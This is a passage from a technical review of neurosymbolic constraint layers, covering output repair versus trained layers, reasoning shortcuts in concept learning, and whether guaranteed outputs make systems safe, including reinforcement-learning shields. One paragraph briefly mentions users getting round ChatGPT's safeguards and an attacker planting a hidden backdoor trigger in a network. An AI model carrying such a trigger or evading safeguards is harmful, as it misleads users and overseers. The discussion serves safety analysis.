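| 4 | −1.58 ± 1.29 | +1.60 ± 0.62 | +3.14 ± 1.21 | 4.04% | 0.00% |

The task was hardest for the plain network at a ratio of about 2. Looser constraints rule out few outputs, and tighter ones leave so few that the network can easily learn them.

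At a ratio of 2, solver repair gained 3.86 points out of a possible 10.46, so a little over a third of the forbidden outputs became entirely correct. The repair did not use the network's probabilities, and weighting each change by its log-odds would probably have gained more. But the test may have favoured solver repair, because the same procedure had produced the correct answers in step 4.

In a further experiment at a ratio of 2, they varied the number of training examples:

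| Training examples | CCN+ | Solver repair | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.82 | +5.29 | +8.36 |
| 400 | +0.02 | +6.14 | +9.40 |
| 4,000 | −0.59 | +2.91 | +6.14 |
| 8,000 | −0.89 | +2.40 | +4.82 |
| 16,000 | −1.31 | +1.70 | +3.91 |

CCN+ fell below the plain network as the training set grew. The shortfall at 16,000 examples is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but the shortfalls at 4,000 and 8,000 could easily be due to chance.

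For numerical outputs, the disjunctive refinement layer did worse still. At a ratio of 2, it raised the average error by about 38%, while solver repair lowered it by about 3%. The argument that repair cannot hurt does not extend to numerical outputs when there is a gap between the allowed values. If y must be at most 3 or at least 7, and the true value is 7, repair changes a prediction of 4.5 to 3 and increases the error from 2.5 to 4. In these experiments, however, moving to the nearest allowed output reduced the average error at every ratio.

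### Semantic loss and circuit layers

The NeSySy experiments left out semantic loss and the semantic probabilistic layer, so they do not show that layers in general do worse than repair. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026) tested both methods on four artificial datasets. Each constraint came from an ontology, a formal description of classes and the relations between them. The paper trained the networks on 1,000 examples, tested them on 500, and averaged the results over three runs. It also tested DeepProbLog, an older system that combines neural networks with logic programs.

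| Exact match | Plain network | Semantic loss, best weight | DeepProbLog | Semantic probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 13.4% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 21.9% |
| Dataset 2 | 30.6% | 31.1% | 5.1% | 50.0% |
| Dataset 3 | 6.1% | 6.3% | 2.1% | 25.6% |
| Dataset 4 | 16.4% | 15.2% | 2.1% | 29.1% |

DeepProbLog had the lowest exact match on every dataset, even though its outputs were consistent at least 99.8% of the time. The semantic probabilistic layer had the highest, and its outputs were always consistent. Consistency alone is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. The layer can represent correlations between labels, which may explain much of its lead.

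Lazzari and colleagues also say that a larger weight on semantic loss improves consistency but lowers exact match. However, exact match differs by at most half a point between weights, which is within the variation between runs. The plain network's reported consistency rates on datasets 3 and 4, 0.7% and 13.3%, are lower than its exact match rates, which is impossible if the correct answers satisfy the ontology.

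### Why training through a layer can backfire

Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest that CCN+ does poorly because it corrects one label at a time instead of finding the nearest allowed output. This could explain why it gained less than solver repair, but not why it did worse than the plain network. Adding CCN+ to the finished plain network could not have lowered exact match, so unless the lower score was due to chance, training through the layer must have caused it.

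One possible cause is that the loss corrects the wrong label, as when ordinary cross-entropy raised the "cat" score for a picture of a horse. Another is that the layer fixes violations that the network should learn to avoid. *Only Project Once* (Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge, 2026) studies methods that run several repair steps during training and penalise only the violations that remain. When the repair succeeds, no violations remain to penalise, so training does little to make the network satisfy the constraint itself. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude from theory that using the constraint to correct outputs during training favours networks that violate it more, whereas a penalty favours networks that violate it less.

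Training can also be unstable at the start, when the network's outputs are far from satisfying the constraints. *DiffSlack* (2026), a method for numerical constraints, therefore starts with a penalty and adds its projection layer only in a second stage.

For optimisation problems, by contrast, where the network has to find the best allowed solution, the evidence favours training with the layer. On one such benchmark, the network in *Pinet* (2025) came about ten times closer to the optimum when it was trained with the projection layer than when the layer was added only for testing. Aebersold and colleagues also found that repairing outputs at test time gave allowed but poor solutions.

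Repair finds the nearest allowed point, which may not be the best one. Suppose the objective to minimize is (x − 2)² + 9(y − 2)², and x + y must not exceed 2. Without the limit, the best solution is x = 2 and y = 2, where the objective is 0. The nearest allowed point is x = 1 and y = 1, where the objective is 10, but at x = 0.2 and y = 1.8 it is only 3.6. A network that learns from labelled examples has less of this problem, because its training targets already satisfy the constraints. This may be why training with CASPER added almost nothing to using it at prediction time.

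Aebersold and colleagues propose a compromise. During training, they run a single repair step without sending gradients through it, and use the violation left after that step to decide how heavily to penalise the network's own output. The network learns to produce solutions that nearly satisfy the constraints, and up to ten repair steps at prediction time correct the remaining violations. On a power-grid benchmark, training was 2.5 times faster than with DC3, an established repair method.

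### Computing time

Repair adds computation only during prediction and avoids the weighted model count that semantic loss and the semantic probabilistic layer need for training. *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* also points out that if the network was trained without the constraint, an engineer can change the constraint without retraining.

Marra and colleagues warn that guaranteeing that each prediction satisfies the constraints can take substantially more computation than using the constraints to guide training. In the NeSySy experiments, compiling the disjunctive refinement layer timed out at ratios above 2, while the solver handled every setting.

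### Whether more data makes constraints unnecessary

The falling gains in NeSySy suggest that constraints help mainly when data are scarce. *Position* (2026) makes a stronger case with Sudoku. NeurASP, which is given the rules, satisfied them all after 25 training examples, while a network that had to learn the rules needed 216,000 for comparable results. But this comparison mostly shows that a network needs a lot of data to learn the rules of Sudoku, and someone who already has the rules has no reason to make a network learn them.

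Constraints don't always help more when labels are scarce. In NeSySy, solver repair helped more with 400 examples than with 80. *Prototype-Rule Neurosymbolic Regularization for Rank-Constrained Tensor Neural Networks under Label Scarcity* (2026) found that the benefit of a rule-based penalty varied with the dataset and the network, and did not grow steadily as labels became scarcer. On one dataset, the full method did worse than the network without rules in all seven test splits.

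The gains can also persist in larger networks. *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* compared networks of many sizes on handwritten digits and two image hierarchies. Choosing the most probable output that satisfied the constraint significantly improved exact match at every size. The gain shrank as the networks grew but levelled off above zero. Also using the constraint during training helped most in the early stages and made little difference later.

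The sequential model had the highest exact match in every NeSySy comparison, which could also mean that an expressive enough network learns the constraint from examples and needs no rules. But the constraints there may have been unusually easy to learn. At a ratio of 2, the default generator produced only about 75 different label combinations in 3,000 examples, so a model could do well by learning which combinations are common. The Warcraft maps, by contrast, have about ten billion valid paths, and training can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

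Even in NeSySy, 1.12% of the sequential model's outputs violated the constraint at a ratio of 2. More training data might reduce this share but, as *Position* argues, could never guarantee that it reaches zero. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding solver repair to the sequential model. If every correct output satisfies the constraint, this would remove all violations without lowering exact match, and could raise exact match by at most 1.12 points.

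## What a satisfied constraint says about the truth of the labels

A program that attaches no labels to any photograph satisfies every class hierarchy, because a rule such as "cat implies animal" applies only once a label is present. Its consistency rate is 100%, and even its Hamming score can be high. The largest hierarchy that Ahmed and colleagues tested has 499 classes. If each photograph had five correct labels, the program would get 494 of the 499 right, or 99%, but its exact match would be zero.

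A network satisfies "if P, then Q" vacuously when it does so only because it never predicts P. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) warns that training can produce this result, especially when few examples have labels and the constraint provides most of the supervision. For example, a network can reduce the semantic loss for "cat implies animal" to zero by never predicting "cat", without learning to recognize animals.

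A program that answers "animal" for every photograph would also satisfy a further rule requiring at least one label. In general, if a constraint mentions only labels and allows at least one combination of them, a program can satisfy it by always returning that combination, without looking at the input. Consistency rules out some wrong answers, but many may remain, as with CASPER's routes on the larger Warcraft maps, which were valid but mostly suboptimal.

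### Labels that the training data leave out

Labelled examples normally prevent such useless solutions, but how well depends on which labels they include. Buleshnyi and colleagues distinguish learning with constraints, where the training data give the correct value of every label, from distant supervision, where the data give only a consequence of some hidden labels. The network must infer these hidden labels, which are usually called concepts.

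Suppose the rule is "animal if and only if cat or dog", and a network calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat. If the training photographs carry all three labels, the ordinary loss penalises the network. If they carry only the label "animal", the network gets a perfect score, because anything it calls a dog is also an animal and nothing in the data connects the word "cat" with cats.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) introduces this problem and connects it to the older question of how symbols come to stand for things in the world. The paper points out that a concept in a trained network may stand for something other than what its name suggests, though people tend to assume the name is accurate, as it would be in an ordinary logic program.

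The earlier experiments on class hierarchies, driving videos and Warcraft routes had labels for everything in the constraints. The problem described below arises when some of those labels are missing.

### A swap that no sum reveals

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a small example. A network sees pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and the training data give only the sum of each pair. Two kinds of pair occur:

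- an image of 0 with an image of 3, labelled 3
- an image of 1 with an image of 2, labelled 3

The network could read every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1. The second pair then becomes 2 + 1, which is still 3. If each kind of image must get a different reading, eight readings fit the data:

| Image of 0 | Image of 1 | Image of 2 | Image of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
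| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Only the first row is correct, and more images of the same two kinds of pair would not help the network find it. If different images can share a reading, there are 16 solutions, since each pair can independently be read as 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 or 3 + 0.

The mistake shows up only on new combinations. A network that has learned the second row reads an image of 1 next to an image of 3 as "2 and 3" and gives the sum as 5 instead of 4. A constraint layer would accept this output because the constraint only requires the sum to match the predicted digits.

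### Defining and counting shortcuts

Such a solution is called a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a distribution over concepts that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training labels but differs from the true distribution of the concepts. A shortcut differs from an ordinary error, which better training could remove, because it already fits the training labels as well as the correct solution does.

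To count shortcuts, they consider networks that always read the same true concepts in the same way. Let g be the true concepts, α(g) the network's reading of them, and β the rule that computes the label from the concepts. A reading fits the data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g that occurs in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of functions α that fit, minus one for the correct reading.

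Their main example is a self-driving car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. The training data record only whether the car should stop. Of the four combinations of the two concepts, only the one with neither a pedestrian nor a red light means "go", so the network has to read it correctly. The other three all mean "stop", so the network can read each as any of the three. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings that fit the data, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. In one shortcut, the network reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian.

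A car whose network mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops at the right times, even if the training data contain every possible combination. The mistake causes trouble when an engineer reuses the concepts under a different rule. If an ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency, the same network would drive on when people are in the road.

### Shortcuts on real driving images

Marconato and colleagues looked for this problem in BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 16,000 training images. A network had to predict 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the road was clear, and DeepProbLog derived four actions from them. Its logic guaranteed that the actions obeyed rules such as "stop implies not move forward". For "move forward" and "stop" alone, the researchers counted 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ readings of the concepts that fit, or about 10⁶⁹¹.

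The table gives average F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action and concept labels, and an entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The network that learned only from actions predicted them better than the one that also learned from concept labels, although its concepts were much worse. For some actions, it gave every scene the same combination of concepts. Shortcuts probably account for only about 20 of the 60 points missing from its concept score, because even a network trained directly on the concept labels scored only 60.3.

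### What makes a shortcut possible

Marconato and colleagues name four causes of shortcuts: the rule, the combinations in the training data, the architecture and the loss. Whether β(α(g)) = β(g) holds depends on the rule and on those combinations. The architecture limits which readings α the network can learn, and the loss can penalise some readings that fit the labels.

Whether a shortcut exists depends most on the rule that maps concepts to labels. If the label is 2 × C₁ + C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are yes-or-no concepts, every combination has its own label, from 0 to 3, and no shortcut exists. If the label is "C₁ or C₂", three of the four combinations share a label, as in the driving example.

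More varied data can rule out wrong labels. In the four-digit example, adding a pair of 1s, labelled 2, forces the network to classify the image of 1 as 1, and it must then classify the image of 2 as 2. A pair of 0s determines the labels of the other two images in the same way. But for some rules, even complete data are not enough. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on every combination of three bits, labelled only by whether the number of 1s was odd. Four combinations share each label, and a network can map each input to any of the four with the same label, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings fit the data.

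The architecture determines how many of these readings the network can learn. If one small network reads each bit separately and in the same way, only the correct reading fits when the number of bits is odd, because swapping 0 and 1 everywhere would turn an odd number of 1s into an even number. With two bits, the swap leaves the label unchanged, so the networks of van Krieken and colleagues could read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 and still correctly classify whether two digits differed.

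Marconato and colleagues tested both architectures on the three bits and on sums of two handwritten digits, with all 100 pairs of digits in the training data. For each method, they trained about 30 networks that fitted the labels almost perfectly, then counted how many had learned a shortcut. Logic Tensor Networks are a method based on fuzzy logic.

| Method | Three bits, read together | Two digits, read together | Either task, read separately |
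|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 82.9% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% | 0% |

An engineer can easily have a network process each digit separately when each has its own image. Pedestrians and red lights appear in the same picture, so the engineer would have to find them before splitting the input this way.

A theorem reported in the 2025 introduction by Marconato and colleagues gives some support to the result for digits. It applies to a single network that reads each of two digits separately. As wrong sums become rare, the share of misread digits is at most proportional to the square root of the share of wrong sums. This bound is weak, because even if only one sum in 10,000 were wrong, roughly one digit in 100 could still be misread.

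### When the training data leave pairs out

Separate reading was no longer enough when the 2023 experiments used only 16 of the 100 pairs. In this task, called MNIST-EvenOdd, even digits appeared only with even digits and odd digits only with odd ones. No digit appeared with itself. Solving the equations for the observed sums gives six possible readings of the even digits and six of the odd digits, so 36 readings fit. (Marconato and colleagues give 49, because they count seven readings on each side. Two of those seven do not solve the equations, and they leave out one that does.)

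They tried three remedies:

- Reconstruction: a second network has to redraw the images from the predicted concepts, so different digits need different readings.
- Concept labels: some images of 4 and 9 carry their correct digit.
- Entropy: an extra loss term rewards the network for using all ten digits equally often over the whole dataset.

The table gives the F1 score for the individual digits.

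| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without a remedy, the networks misread nearly every digit, although the network with semantic loss scored 99.3 on the sums.

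Only two of the 36 readings give all ten digits different values. One is correct, and the other maps the even digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and the odd digits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 to 6, 8, 0, 2 and 4. Images of 4 and 8 then become 9 and 3, which still add up to 12. Reconstruction fails to rule out this second reading because each of the wrong digits always stands for the same shape, so a network can redraw every image from them. The entropy term cannot distinguish the two readings either.

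The concept labels alone should have been enough, but they rarely were. Fixing the readings of 4 and 9 leaves only the correct solution. Counting the solutions shows whether only the correct one fits, but training may still fail to find it.

### Several tasks at once

Another remedy is to give the network a second task that uses the same concepts, so that its reading of them has to fit both sets of labels. Marconato and colleagues tested this with the digit pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), whose sums are 1, 2 and 4. With one shortcut, the network reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and still gets every sum right. But it would then compute the product of 0 and 2 as 1 × 1 = 1 instead of 0, so this shortcut fails if the network also has to predict products.

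With sums alone, every method scored 0.0 on the digits. With products alone, scores ranged from 37.6 to 78.1, partly because the image of 2 appeared only next to a 0, so any reading of it gave the right product. With both tasks, scores ranged from 98.3 to 99.8. This required no digit labels, but every pair needed a second label.

The second task has to rule out the wrong readings that the first allows. Suppose the training data contain only 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. Exchanging 4 and 5 changes neither the sum nor the product, so labels for both don't leave only the correct reading, although the 2025 introduction claims they do. Adding a label for whether the first digit is larger would exclude that exchange. For real images, an engineer may not find a natural task that rules out the remaining wrong readings.

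### The price of concept labels

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but the number of labels needed depends on the task. In the four-digit example, labelling the image of 1 reduces the eight readings to two, and labelling the image of 0 as well leaves one. (Takemura and colleagues say that the first label leaves four, which is right only if different images can be read as the same digit.) But if a network processes a whole scene at once, it can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still misclassify the others. Ruling out every shortcut may require labels for all combinations of concepts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

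A version that needs fewer labels uses prototypes, which are a few labelled examples of each concept. The network has to identify a concept by how close an image is to these examples in the network's internal representation. According to the 2025 introduction, this can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full concept labels do, if the concepts form separate clusters in that representation. That is a strong assumption for crowded street scenes.

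The introduction compares ten remedies across arithmetic, logic and driving tasks. Researchers had tried four of them on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and prototypes. None of the four prevented all shortcuts, partly because the labels were poor. In many of the scenes where the car could turn left, the annotators had marked the concepts that would justify the turn as absent, so the network learned to predict their absence.

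### Finding shortcuts before and after training

An engineer can estimate the number of shortcuts before training a network, because it depends only on the rule, the combinations in the data and the kinds of reading the network can learn. rsbench, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024, includes a program called countrss that turns the conditions on α into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. The estimate assumes that the network reads each concept separately, since the formula would otherwise be far too large. The suite also includes tasks that let the user adjust how common shortcuts are.

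Takemura and colleagues instead check whether any shortcut exists. Their program searches for a second reading that fits and, if it finds one, adds constraints until only the intended reading remains. Checking only whether two concepts can be swapped can miss shortcuts. If the only facts in the training data are that symbol B follows A, C follows B and A follows C, the network can shift all three meanings round by one place, although no swap of just two would fit. Takemura and colleagues prove that confirming the absence of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

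Comparing a trained network's concept predictions with concept labels on a test set reveals shortcuts directly. rsbench also measures concept collapse, the share of possible concept combinations that the network never predicts. In the driving example, a network that reports only a red light for all three "stop" combinations uses two of the four possible combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. If it instead swaps pedestrians and red lights, it uses all four and its collapse is zero, although it mislabels every scene that contains just one of them.

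Without concept labels, an engineer can train several networks and compare their readings. In the four-digit example, one network may read an image of 1 as a 1, while another reads it as a 2. Both get every training sum right, but their average assigns 50% to each digit, which shows that the sums don't determine which reading is correct. BEARS, a method from 2024, uses such an ensemble to identify uncertain concepts. It doesn't correct them, but an engineer can use it to decide which ones to label first. The networks have to learn different solutions, because if they all learn the same shortcut, their readings will match.

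A single network whose output layer treats concepts as independent cannot replace the ensemble, because it cannot represent uncertainty about which combination of concepts is correct. Van Krieken and colleagues made this argument about semantic loss.

### Whether a hard layer helps

There is no mathematical reason to expect fewer shortcuts from DeepProbLog, whose hard layer guarantees that the label agrees with the predicted concepts, than from semantic loss, which is a training penalty. Suppose the digits in two images add up to 3. The network gives the first image a 60% chance of being 1 and a 40% chance of being 2, and gives the second a 40% chance of being 1 and a 60% chance of being 2. The probability that the digits add up to 3 is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. DeepProbLog trains the network to raise this probability, and the semantic loss is its negative logarithm, 0.654. Swapping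 the probabilities of 1 and 2 in both images leaves both values unchanged.

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) observes that DeepProbLog's reasoning layer affects the network exactly as semantic loss does. Marconato and colleagues prove that DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks admit the same shortcuts if the concepts determine the label and each network assigns all its probability to one set of concept values for each input.

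On the three-bit task, both DeepProbLog and semantic loss always learned a shortcut. On the two-digit task, DeepProbLog learned one in 96.7% of networks and semantic loss in 82.9%, a difference of about four networks in 30, which could be chance. On MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog recovered the digits much better than semantic loss when both were trained with concept labels and the entropy term, but worse when they were trained with concept labels alone. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the guarantee, because the semantic loss version also had an extra network layer to predict the sum.

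These experiments did not include the semantic probabilistic layer, the max-based layer or CCN+. The 2025 introduction does extend part of the theory to the semantic probabilistic layer. Any shortcut in which that layer is uncertain between several readings is a mixture of shortcuts in which it is certain, so a task with no certain shortcuts has no uncertain ones either. Whether shortcuts exist depends on the task and the network's architecture, and guaranteeing that the output satisfies the constraint does not change this.

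## Whether guaranteed outputs make a system safe

A driving program that reports a green light at every red one never breaks the rule "not red light, or not green light". Its outputs are always consistent, and it is dangerous. To argue from guaranteed outputs to safe behaviour, an engineer needs at least five premises:

1. Every output satisfies the formula.
2. The formula excludes every harmful output.
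3. The labels are true of the world.
4. The system affects the world only through these outputs.
5. Any harm shows in a single output, not only in a sequence of them.

If all five premises hold, the system can do no harm, but a constraint layer guarantees only the first. The table shows whether each premise holds for the driving rule and for a system that recommends medicines, whose layer excludes every pair on a list of dangerous combinations.

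| Premise | Driving | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Every output satisfies the formula | A layer can prove this. | A layer can prove this. |
| The formula excludes every harmful output | False: it allows "green" at a red light. | False: three drugs may be dangerous together although each pair is safe. |
| The labels are true | False whenever the network misreads the light. | Partly true: the patient may also take a drug that the system does not know about. |
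| Only these outputs matter | False if the car also uses the predicted position of each object. | False if the system also writes a note about the dose. |
| Harm shows in single outputs | False: the label may flicker between red and green from one video frame to the next. | False: permitted daily doses may add up to a harmful amount. |

The driving rule does little for safety because safety depends on whether its labels match the world. Predicting "green" is correct at a green light and could kill someone at a red one, but a formula that mentions only labels must allow "green" in both cases or forbid it in both. Forbidding it would remove the danger, but the car could then never pass a traffic light. More training data may reduce misreadings, but a network can fit all its training labels and still have learned a reasoning shortcut.

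In the medicines case, the labels are instructions to take particular drugs. A patient who takes only the drugs in a single recommendation will never combine an excluded pair, however badly the network has misjudged the illness. A layer improves safety most when, as here, the formula directly rules out the harmful act. But it doesn't guarantee a good recommendation, since recommending no drugs also satisfies every exclusion.

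### The case for a narrow guarantee

Constraint layers are designed to guarantee outputs that satisfy given constraints, which is a weaker claim than safety. The argument for them is that a layer rules out a specified failure for every input, including untested ones.

Testing cannot guarantee that a system will never produce a forbidden output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper adds that an attacker could plant a trigger in a network and make the trigger cryptographically hard to detect. Such a trigger could make the medicines system recommend a useless drug, but it could not make the system recommend an excluded pair as long as the output layer is intact.

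The proof also holds no matter how an engineer retrains the network, and people can read the specification. A pharmacist can read the list of excluded drug pairs, notice that one is missing and ask for it to be added, which is impossible with a rule that exists only in a network's weights.

An output layer that excludes a list of failures is worth having in a system that recommends medicines, but it is not enough reason to call the system safe.

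### A scale for assurances

Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, offer a way to compare such promises. RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning, and each of the four has its own scale. The scale for assurances runs roughly as follows:

- At one end are networks trained without any requirements, which need checking from outside.
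- In the middle are systems that treat requirements as soft or hard constraints. These include fuzzy-logic penalties, and also "shield layers" that give forbidden outputs zero probability, such as methods that keep a language model's text within a grammar.
- At the other end are networks "verified by design", with the requirements built into their architecture.

The middle of this scale is too broad to help an engineer much in choosing a method. It groups a penalty that guarantees nothing about any single output with a layer whose guarantee is proven for every output. The far end is also hard to separate from the middle. Chiatti and colleagues cite CCN+ as an example of an assurance enforced through the architecture, but a layer that assigns zero probability to invalid outputs guarantees the same thing about the final output. They acknowledge that their treatment is only qualitative and still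 needs formal definitions and metrics.

The scale measures how firmly a system meets its requirements, so a system can rank highest even if its requirements are wrong. Chiatti and colleagues similarly argue that the assurances of networks with built-in physical laws depend on the assumed physics being correct.

### Shields that plan ahead

A car needs limits on what it does as well as on what it reports. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. It gradually learns a policy, a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, add a shield, a separate program that blocks unsafe actions during training and afterwards. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the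 agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe.

A shield's specification can cover whole sequences of events. A program can check "the tank always holds at least one litre" one moment at a time, but to check "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", it must record when the valve opened. Both are safety specifications in the technical sense, meaning that every violation happens at a definite point and nothing later can undo it. "The patient eventually recovers" is not a safety specification, because no period of illness, however long, rules out a later recovery.

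To find out which actions are safe, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the task as a game between the system and its environment:

1. Mark every state that breaks the specification as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if the environment has a move after which every action by the system leads to a lost state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no new states.

The shield then permits only actions that keep the system out of lost states, whatever the environment does.

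In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Suppose the car is five squares from the edge and moving at three squares per step. At each step it can speed up by one, keep its speed or slow down by one, and then moves at the new speed.

| Action | Squares moved | Squares left | Squares needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| speed up | 4 | 1 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | blocks |
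| keep speed | 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | blocks |
| slow down | 2 | 3 | 1 | allows |

None of the three actions takes the car over the edge on this step. A layer that checked only for an immediate fall would allow all three, even though two of them make a later fall unavoidable.

The shield therefore deals with harm that builds up over a sequence, but it needs a model of the environment. The model can be coarse and leave out anything that does not affect safety, but Alshiekh and colleagues require it to be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real environment might do. A car moving at three squares per step needs three squares to stop if its brakes always work, and six if they may fail for one step. A shield that assumes the brakes always work would let the car get too close to the edge on an icy road, even though its safety proof would still hold for the model.

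The shield also needs accurate information about the current state. Alshiekh and colleagues mention a rule against jumping red lights as one that a shield could enforce. If a network classifies the light, the shield can guarantee only that the car stops when the network classifies it as red.

### Shields with uncertain sensors

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, drop the assumption of perfect sensors. Their shield, developed mainly at KU Leuven in Belgium, estimates the probability that each action is safe and adjusts the policy accordingly:

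new probability of an action = old probability × P(safe | action) / Z

Z is the sum of old probability × P(safe | action) over all actions. The semantic probabilistic layer uses the same formula, but its factor c is always 0 or 1, while P(safe | action) can be any value from 0 to 1.

In their example, a car's sensors give a probability of 0.8 of an obstacle in front, 0.2 of one on the left and 0.5 of one on the right. Accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. To complete the example, suppose that steering towards an obstacle always causes a crash and that the other two actions are always safe.

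| Action | Old probability | Probability of being safe | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| steer left | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| steer right | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

The shield lowers the probability of a crash from 48% to 32%, but accelerating is still the car's most frequent action. Yang and colleagues prove that, under the shield's own safety model, the shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original. When the sensors are uncertain, this result is much weaker than a hard guarantee, although the paper calls the resulting policies "safe-by-construction".

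Training also uses semantic loss because unsafe actions remain possible. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the shielded policy acts safely. For the car, it is −ln 0.68, or about 0.39.

The new shield was tested on three simple games. In two, the agent collected stars while avoiding fires, which stayed still in one game and moved in the other. In the third, it drove round a track and had to keep off the grass. With perfect sensors, the agent with the new shield had 50.2% fewer violations than an ordinary agent and 25.7% fewer than an agent with a conventional shield, which classifies each action as safe or unsafe. With noisy sensors, the reductions were 51.3% and 24.5%. The agent with the new shield also earned slightly more reward on average than the other two.

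About half the violations remained, even with perfect sensors. The count covers all of training, and a fully trained agent may do better. The ordinary agent had no safety sensors, so some of the improvement over it may come from the extra information. The comparison between the two shields is fairer because both had the same sensors and rules. But even the "noisy" sensors were more than 99% accurate, so the experiments provide little evidence about how the shields would perform with much less reliable sensors, such as cameras in fog.

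In the racing game, the conventional shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected nearby grass but did not capture the car's inertia, so the shield was often wrong about which actions were safe, and the agent could not override it. The probabilistic shield halved the violations.

Looking further ahead helps, but it soon becomes expensive. Yang and colleagues measured this in the game with moving fires:

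| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Seconds per evaluation | Violations (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | not reported |

Looking four steps ahead in a small game already takes 27 seconds, which is far too slow for a car. Writing the rules is also an obstacle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that looking several steps ahead requires the logic program to describe how the world will change, which may be cumbersome to specify exactly.

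### Adding a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to give the model of the environment a much larger role. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

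Dalrymple and colleagues include a world model because, without one, a specification can only relate inputs to outputs, while people usually care about outcomes. They also require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and to be conservative where feasible. A system that met this requirement would address both harm through other channels and harm that accumulates.

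Suppose drug A is dangerous in combination with drug C, and some patients take C without telling their doctor. The three components could then look like this:

- The world model gives a probability of at most 0.02 that a patient secretly takes C, and of at most 0.1 that taking both drugs causes a serious reaction.
- The specification allows a risk of at most 0.001 per recommendation.
- The verifier multiplies 0.02 by 0.1 and gets 0.002, so recommending A fails.

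If a pharmacist's check reduces the probability of undeclared C to 0.005, the risk falls to 0.0005 and the recommendation passes. An output layer can then enforce the rule "do not recommend A unless the record shows a pharmacist's check" for every patient.

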